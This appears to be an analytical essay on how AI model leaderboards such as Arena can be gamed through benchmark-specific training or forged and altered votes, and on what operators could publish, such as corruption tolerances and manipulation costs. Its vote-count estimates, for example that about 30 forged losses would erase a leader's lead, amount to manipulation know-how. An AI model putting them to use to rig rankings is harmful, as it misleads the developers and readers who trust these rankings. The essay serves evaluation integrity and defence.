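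Arena's customers pay for the battles, votes and prompts they use, according to the research firm Sacra, so Arena earns more when developers test more. Sacra notes in *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* that Arena has run more than 300 tests of unreleased models while ranking more than 400 public ones. Sacra sees this as a "structural conflict of perception" even if the scoring is sound.

In the notes to the Latent Space interview, Arena calls its public leaderboard "a charity". It says that developers can't pay to add or remove a model, and that the scores come from millions of real votes. There is no public evidence that Arena has sold a rank.

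That answer leaves out a subtler conflict, since strict rules could reduce the company's income. A limit on private variants, for example, would mean less testing. Arena's policy does not mention whether developers pay for these tests, so outsiders can't tell how much revenue would be at risk.

Arena also has a strong commercial reason to be strict, because developers are paying for a ranking that people trust. It is well placed to enforce its rules, since Yupp, the only other startup offering crowdsourced model comparisons, closed in March 2026, according to The Next Web. But that also leaves visitors who lose confidence in Arena with no similar site to turn to.

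### Why developers keep training for the test

Developers can also raise their scores by training for the kind of task in a benchmark, without using the test questions or breaking any rules. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, analyse this as a game. The benchmark's designer first announces how it will test the models. The developers then decide, at the same time, how much to spend on benchmark-specific training. Each developer's payoff is a reward that depends on its model's rank, minus the cost of that training.

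The researchers ask whether this game has a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own. They prove that in any equilibrium, better models rank at least as high as worse ones. The developer of the worst model would gain nothing by spending, so it spends nothing. The developer of the next-worst model can therefore stay ahead without spending, and the same reasoning applies to each developer up to the leader. The only possible equilibrium is therefore one in which nobody trains for the benchmark.

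That equilibrium fails if, for any model,

cost of overtaking the model above < reward for moving up one place.

Suppose first place is worth $60,000 more than second, and the second-placed developer can overtake the leader with $5,000 of training. It does so, and the leader responds by training too. Each developer keeps outspending the other until staying ahead would cost more than $60,000. One then stops spending, the other cuts back, and the contest starts again. The ranking at any moment depends partly on who trained last, so it may not reflect the models' underlying quality.

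Under the theorem, this instability requires a difference in reward that is large compared with the cost of overtaking, although the paper attributes it in two places to "flat" or small differences. It is therefore worst when most of the reward goes to first place, as it does in the betting on Arena, and when models have nearly equal scores. Chen and colleagues expect scores to cluster this way on old benchmarks where every leading model does well, and on new ones where every model does badly.

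### Tuning every model before the test

A benchmark designer can raise the cost of overtaking, though it can't control how much customers or investors reward a high rank. One way is tune-before-test, in which the evaluator trains every model on the same small amount of task data before testing it. Because extra training helps less as a model approaches its limit, a developer's own preparation adds little after this tuning, so overtaking a better model takes much more of it. If the tuning makes every one-place climb cost at least as much as it is worth, the game has an equilibrium in which no developer trains for the benchmark and the ranking reflects quality.

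Chen and colleagues estimated the effect of tuning with five sizes of Qwen2.5 on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. They trained the models for up to 3,000 steps, with eight examples per step, and fitted a curve to each model's accuracy. By their estimate, the fewest extra steps any model needed to overtake the one above it rose from 18 without tuning to 384,668 after 3,000 steps of tuning.

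The second number comes from extending the curves more than a hundred times beyond the training they describe, so it is only a rough guide. A large developer could still do that much training. At eight examples per step, it comes to about 3.1 million short examples, 18 times as many as Singh and colleagues used in each training run on arena data. If a higher place were worth a million training steps to a developer, 3,000 steps of tuning would not deter it.

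The theory depends on several conditions:

- With equal training, a better model must score higher.
- Extra training must bring diminishing returns, and each extra unit of it must cost at least as much as the last.
- The worse model's disadvantage, measured in extra training, must not shrink at higher target scores.

The WinoGrande curves fit the theory's conditions on scores, but they come from a single model family and use model size as a proxy for quality. The theory also assumes that developers know how good one another's models are and that scores contain no noise.

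To tune every model, an evaluator must be able to train it, which is easy for models with public weights but requires the developer's cooperation for closed ones. Tuning also uses computing power, and the resulting scores partly reflect how well a model adapts to a task instead of how good it was before tuning. Tuning doesn't stop forged votes on an arena.

### Keeping the tasks secret

Tune-before-test makes training for known tasks less rewarding. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose hiding which kinds of task will be tested, so that the developer doesn't know what to train for. A developer that knows a benchmark covers only coding and maths has reason to neglect everything else, even if it has never seen the questions.

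If an evaluator announces any fixed set of tasks that leaves out some that matter, there are provably cases in which the model that scores best is not the best for society. If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a private set, the developer does best by training for every task it thinks might appear. That can include tasks the evaluator has never thought of, because the developer can't be sure they are not in the set.

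The benefit depends on what the developer believes. Truong and colleagues prove that society's loss is at most

4 × B × d,

where B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a task, and d measures how far the developer's beliefs about the test differ from the true importance of each task, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the beliefs are exactly right, there is no loss. Since the loss can never be more than B, the theorem gives no protection once d reaches 0.25.

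A ranking from one task would be very noisy, but using more tasks reveals more about the test. If the evaluator reveals k tasks per round from a universe of N, the limit on the loss after t rounds is

4 × B × kt / (kt + N).

This version assumes that the developer starts with correct beliefs and learns only from the tasks it sees. The guarantee becomes useless by round 17 if eight of 400 possible tasks are revealed each round, but lasts until round 134 if only one is.

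New questions of the same kind do not solve this problem, because the developer is learning which kinds of tasks to expect. LiveBench regularly rewrites its questions to prevent memorisation, but its coding average still consists of code generation and code completion. Arena constantly receives new questions, but developers can still learn from shared conversations what its visitors tend to ask.

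The evaluator must therefore keep finding kinds of tasks that its test has neglected and give them more weight. Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 tasks, eight skills derived from models' results on MMLU-Pro, and an evaluator that initially knew only four of those skills. The loss rose at first and then fell when the evaluator made these corrections, but without them it grew over 200 rounds, and faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks. Results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and rarely changed them, as happens with many public benchmarks. The simulated developer followed the theory's assumptions, so the result does not show how real companies would respond.

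The researchers also give a formula for the number of tasks to reveal each round. The formula gives only two tasks for a universe of 400, when corrections shift 10% of the test's weight each round and task scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A leaderboard based on two tasks would be too noisy for most readers. The formula adds the variance of the score to the loss from narrow training without weighting either, so a designer who cares more about a stable ranking would reveal more tasks.

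Frequent changes are also difficult in practice. HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, according to Truong and colleagues, while researchers produced hundreds a year. Keeping tasks secret also prevents outsiders from checking the scores.

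## What should be published beside a score?

A leaderboard should print how many corrupted votes or test items its closest claims can withstand, and state which attacker and method of attack that number covers. A dollar figure is easier to understand but goes out of date quickly, and a single robustness score for a whole dataset can hide the dataset's weakest point. No major leaderboard seems to print any of these measures.

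### Four proposals

| What the site would print | Who can calculate it | Data needed | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The corruption tolerance of each claim | The operator, or anyone if the results are public | Wins and losses between the two models | The price of a vote, and tuning to the audience |
| A robustness profile of the dataset | The operator, or anyone if the votes are public | Every vote | How an attacker would get the votes in |
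| The fewest datasets a developer must train on to top the suite | Anyone | Each model's score on each dataset | The price of getting the test items and training on them, and flaws in the grader |
| A cost in dollars | The operator (outsiders can only guess) | Votes needed, account prices, limits per account | Any method of attack that nobody has priced |

With the constant bets that *Certified Corruption Budgets* uses in its experiments, the tolerance for a pair of models depends only on how many battles each has won against the other. Arena could publish those counts for all 90,951 pairs on its Text leaderboard without releasing any conversations, and anyone could then calculate the tolerances.

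Most claims would get no number, though. On SWE-bench Verified, the method could certify an order for only 14 of 55 pairs of models when claims covered every pair at once. A site could also print a certified best rank, which is one plus the number of models certified above a given model. The six highest-scoring models on SWE-bench Verified all have a certified best rank of first. I think this is useful, since the published table shows them in six different places.

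Public data can also be unusable. The maintainers of SWE-bench publish task-by-task outcomes, but the file for Gemini 3 Pro, which had a reported score of 69.6%, marked all 500 tasks as unsolved. Another model had no file, and a third model's file covered only 441 tasks.

For a benchmark suite, Gordienko and colleagues calculate a separate number of datasets for each model. A leaderboard should publish the lowest number among the challengers, because readers need it to judge whether first place is secure. The typical number can be much higher. When models were ranked by mean score on MMLU, it was 16 subjects, yet two challengers needed five or fewer.

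### One score for a whole dataset

Oyarhoseini and colleagues propose a robustness profile with three parts, each of which is normally between 0 and 1:

- The top-1 score is the number of changes needed to replace the leader, divided by the most changes the search may make (5% of the dataset). If the search finds no way to replace the leader, the score is 1.
- The interval score is the share of the models' total uncertainty that remains after a fixed number of well-chosen changes.
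- The global score is Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings after a fixed number of changes. It is 1 if the order stays the same.

They also average the three. The last column below is a recalculation of the top-1 score from the paper's own counts of flipped votes.

| Dataset | Top-1 | Interval | Global | Average | Top-1, recalculated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena, visitors | 0.001 | 0.976 | 0.993 | 0.656 | 0.001 |
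| Chatbot Arena, judge model | 0.000 | 0.975 | 0.992 | 0.656 | 0.002 |
| MT-Bench, experts | 0.048 | 0.955 | 0.985 | 0.662 | 0.274 |
| NBA basketball | 0.003 | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.659 | 0.003 |
| ATP tennis | 0.072 | 0.810 | 0.474 | 0.452 | 0.216 |
| Vision Arena | 0.003 | 0.976 | 0.991 | 0.657 | 0.017 |
| WebDev Arena | 0.004 | 0.579 | 0.782 | 0.455 | 0.023 |

The average barely measures how robust first place is. On the Arena data, flipping three of the 57,477 votes replaces the leader, but the other two parts are close to 1 and raise the average to 0.656. If flipping a single vote were enough, the average would still be 0.656. Tennis has the highest top-1 score of the seven datasets but the lowest average.

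The global score is high on Arena because a few dozen votes can't change the order of 64 models much. A tau of 0.993 means that about 7 of the 2,016 pairs changed order. The score may also depend on how many changes the researchers allowed. Their graph for Arena shows a tau of about 0.994 after 30 well-chosen deletions, so the published score probably reflects a few dozen changes, not 5% of the data. Thirty changes are 0.05% of the Arena votes but 11% of the tennis matches.

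The interval score is the hardest to interpret. It falls when the chosen changes make the models' scores look more precise. The paper counts this as a weakness, which makes sense if an attacker wants a false ranking to look certain, as one might. But an operator also lowers the interval score by collecting the most informative genuine battles, which the paper recommends. Readers would learn more from the number of changes needed to separate two models' intervals in the wrong order, which the paper also reports.

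Only two of the seven published top-1 scores match the recalculation. On MT-Bench, 46 flips out of a maximum of 168 gives 0.274, but the published score is 0.048. Counting deletions instead would give 0.55. The scores for tennis, WebDev Arena and the judge-model version of Arena would fit the paper's counts for a lower place in the ranking, so the counts may have been mixed up, but the definition of the score doesn't specify which kind of change to count.

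The paper warns that the average should not replace its components. A site that wanted to use this work could print "3 flipped votes out of 57,477", which needs no formula and is easy to check.

### Expected cost per success

In cybersecurity, *When Success Rates Mislead*, from Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, proposes publishing a similar dollar figure, the expected cost per success. This is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In one of Irregular's tests, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. In another, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. Without the $224 figure, the 1.7% success rate could make the risk in the first test seem smaller than it is.

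According to Irregular, an update to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.2 already gives the average cost per success on its challenges.

The same calculation would work for a leaderboard. If an attack costs $50,000 and the site's filters stop it four times out of five, the expected cost per success is $250,000. But this assumes the attacker can keep trying. Irregular limits the metric to attackers who can fail without consequence, which may describe an anonymous bettor but not a developer with a reputation to lose.

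Leaderboard operators could also adopt Irregular's rule for tests that no model passes, which is to state how much the evaluator spent before giving up. Auditors who find no way to move a ranking should likewise report what they tried and how much effort they put in.

### What leaderboards publish now

According to its help page, Arena prints a confidence interval, a rank spread, the number of votes and the price of using the model beside each score. It publishes much less about the votes it leaves out. Its changelog lists the dates when the company introduced filters, but not how many votes they removed. On 12 July 2026, for example, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes cast since 1 July. The entry includes neither a reason nor the number of votes excluded.

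Arena must also know how many private variants a developer has tested, because its policy gives each one its own label, but the "preliminary" mark on a released model doesn't show how many. Publishing the number would be the easiest improvement on this list and would let readers correct for luck.

When a test suite's questions are public, only the developer can count the model variants it has tested, because it can run the tests privately as often as it likes.

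For each evaluation in its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis lists the number of questions and repeats, the weight, and whether the test is private. Readers can use these details to estimate part of the sampling error. If a model answers half of the 40 CritPt questions correctly, the choice of questions alone adds a standard error of about 0.8 points to the index. HLE-Diamond has the same weight but 1,000 questions, so the same accuracy there adds about 0.16 points.

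HELM publishes each model's result on each question, so *Certified Corruption Budgets* could calculate HELM's tolerances without the operator's help. The research group Epoch AI gives lower and upper confidence bounds for each model in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index also uses scores that developers reported for some older benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and the confidence bounds would not necessarily reveal a false report.

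None of the four appears to publish a manipulation cost, whether in votes, datasets or dollars.

### A sample label

This label uses the Arena votes that *Certified Corruption Budgets* analysed. The models are old, but the votes are public and the calculation is complete.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | Visitors prefer Claude 3 Opus to Llama 3 70B in direct battles |
| Attacker's goal | To create this lead when Claude 3 Opus is no better |
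| Attacker | An outsider who adds votes, or someone who can alter recorded votes |
| Unit | Votes in battles between these two models |
| Value | Withstands 1,053 forged votes (8.8% of the 11,971 battles) or 517 altered votes (4.3%) |
| Error rate | 5%, for this claim alone |
| Date | Votes cast from April 2023 to August 2024 |
| Cost in dollars | No estimate |
| Routes not covered | Votes on other models, suppressed votes, selection among private variants, tuning to visitors' tastes |

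The value applies to votes already in the record. An attacker trying to reverse the result by adding new votes would need 1,304 forged votes for Llama just to tie the count. Both numbers understate the work because the attacker can't choose which models appear. This pair came up about once in 150 battles, so forging 1,054 votes, one more than the claim withstands, would take about 158,000 battles.

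Because the label covers only direct battles, I would print the claim in full instead of attaching the number to a rank.

A label like this needs frequent updates. According to Epoch AI, no model since GPT-4 has led the Epoch Capabilities Index for much more than three months, so an annual audit would miss many of the leaders.

### Objections to publishing a cost

Publishing the manipulation cost would help attackers somewhat, but they can already work out a good deal from the public tables. In one Arena table, the leader has 1,550 points from 3,309 votes and the runner-up has 1,547 from 15,792. Anyone who knows the Bradley-Terry model can calculate that a forged loss to an equally strong opponent would lower the leader's score by about 0.1 points, so about 30 of them would erase the lead.

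A published tolerance also still holds if attackers read it, because the proof assumes they do. Details of the defences are more sensitive. A site can publish the number of votes without revealing its per-account limits or the thresholds of its fraud filter. It can also keep parts of its audit private, such as the list of influential votes from the check by Huang, Shen and colleagues.

I don't think this fully answers the objection when a bet is about to pay out. Bettors could then use a low number to find an easy target, and the site would do better to delay the update.

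**The most serious objection is that a manipulation cost covers only one route, and attackers take the easiest.** A high number could make readers trust a ranking that somebody had shifted in another way, for example by tuning a model to visitors' tastes.

A leaderboard should state that its manipulation cost covers only one kind of attack, and list the other kinds beside it. If it has measured several attacks in the same unit, it should publish the lowest cost, not the average. It usually can't compare attacks measured in different units, since nobody knows how many forged votes are equivalent to one leaked dataset. A low cost is therefore more informative than a high one, because if 30 votes can change the leader, first place is insecure however difficult the other attacks are.

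The cost of manipulating a leaderboard depends on the attacker. A developer can recognise its own model for free, while an outsider has to train a classifier. Irregular has the same difficulty with hackers, whose costs depend on the tools they already have. A site can deal with this by defining two or three standard attackers and using them for every cost estimate.

The choice of attacker matters more on some datasets than others. On the basketball data, the stronger of Oyarhoseini and colleagues' two attackers needed 55 added games to change the leader, while the weaker one, who can't choose the winner, needed 77. On the tennis data, the search found no solution for the weaker attacker within the 5% limit. On the Arena data, both attackers needed nine added votes. If a site can publish a figure for only one attacker, it should use the stronger one, provided that such an attacker could plausibly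 exist.

Operators could raise a leaderboard's manipulation cost by collecting more votes, without measuring anything better. Forging the ranking would then take more work, but the higher number would not be a sign of quality. For instance, the votes that Arena now counts from converted chats narrowed its intervals but introduced two new biases.

It helps to print the number of forged votes a claim can withstand as a share of all votes, beside the raw count. In the earlier example, a claim based on a 52% win rate over 10,000 battles withstood 157 forged votes, or 1.6% of the total. With 100,000 battles, the same win rate and a smaller bet, the tolerance is about 3,200 votes, or 3.2%. The count is twenty times as large, but the share only doubles, and at this win rate it can never go much above 4%. The increase in the share is legitimate, because a result from a larger sample is less likely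 to be due to luck.

AI agents may make accounts, prompts and model recognition much cheaper, so a dollar figure from last year could make a leaderboard look more robust than it is. Irregular warns of the same problem with its own metric, since a task that costs $500 now might cost $50 in a year. It suggests rerunning the tests regularly and reporting the number of tokens as well as the price.

For an arena, the equivalent is to publish the number of votes and battles first and the dollar cost second, with a date. If the text for training classifiers became ten times cheaper, the simulated $99,000 attack would cost about $9,900, but the attacker would still need 696 votes and 45,000 interactions. Those two counts also change as the arena grows, but the operator can recalculate them from its own records. It has to guess what an attacker pays for an account.
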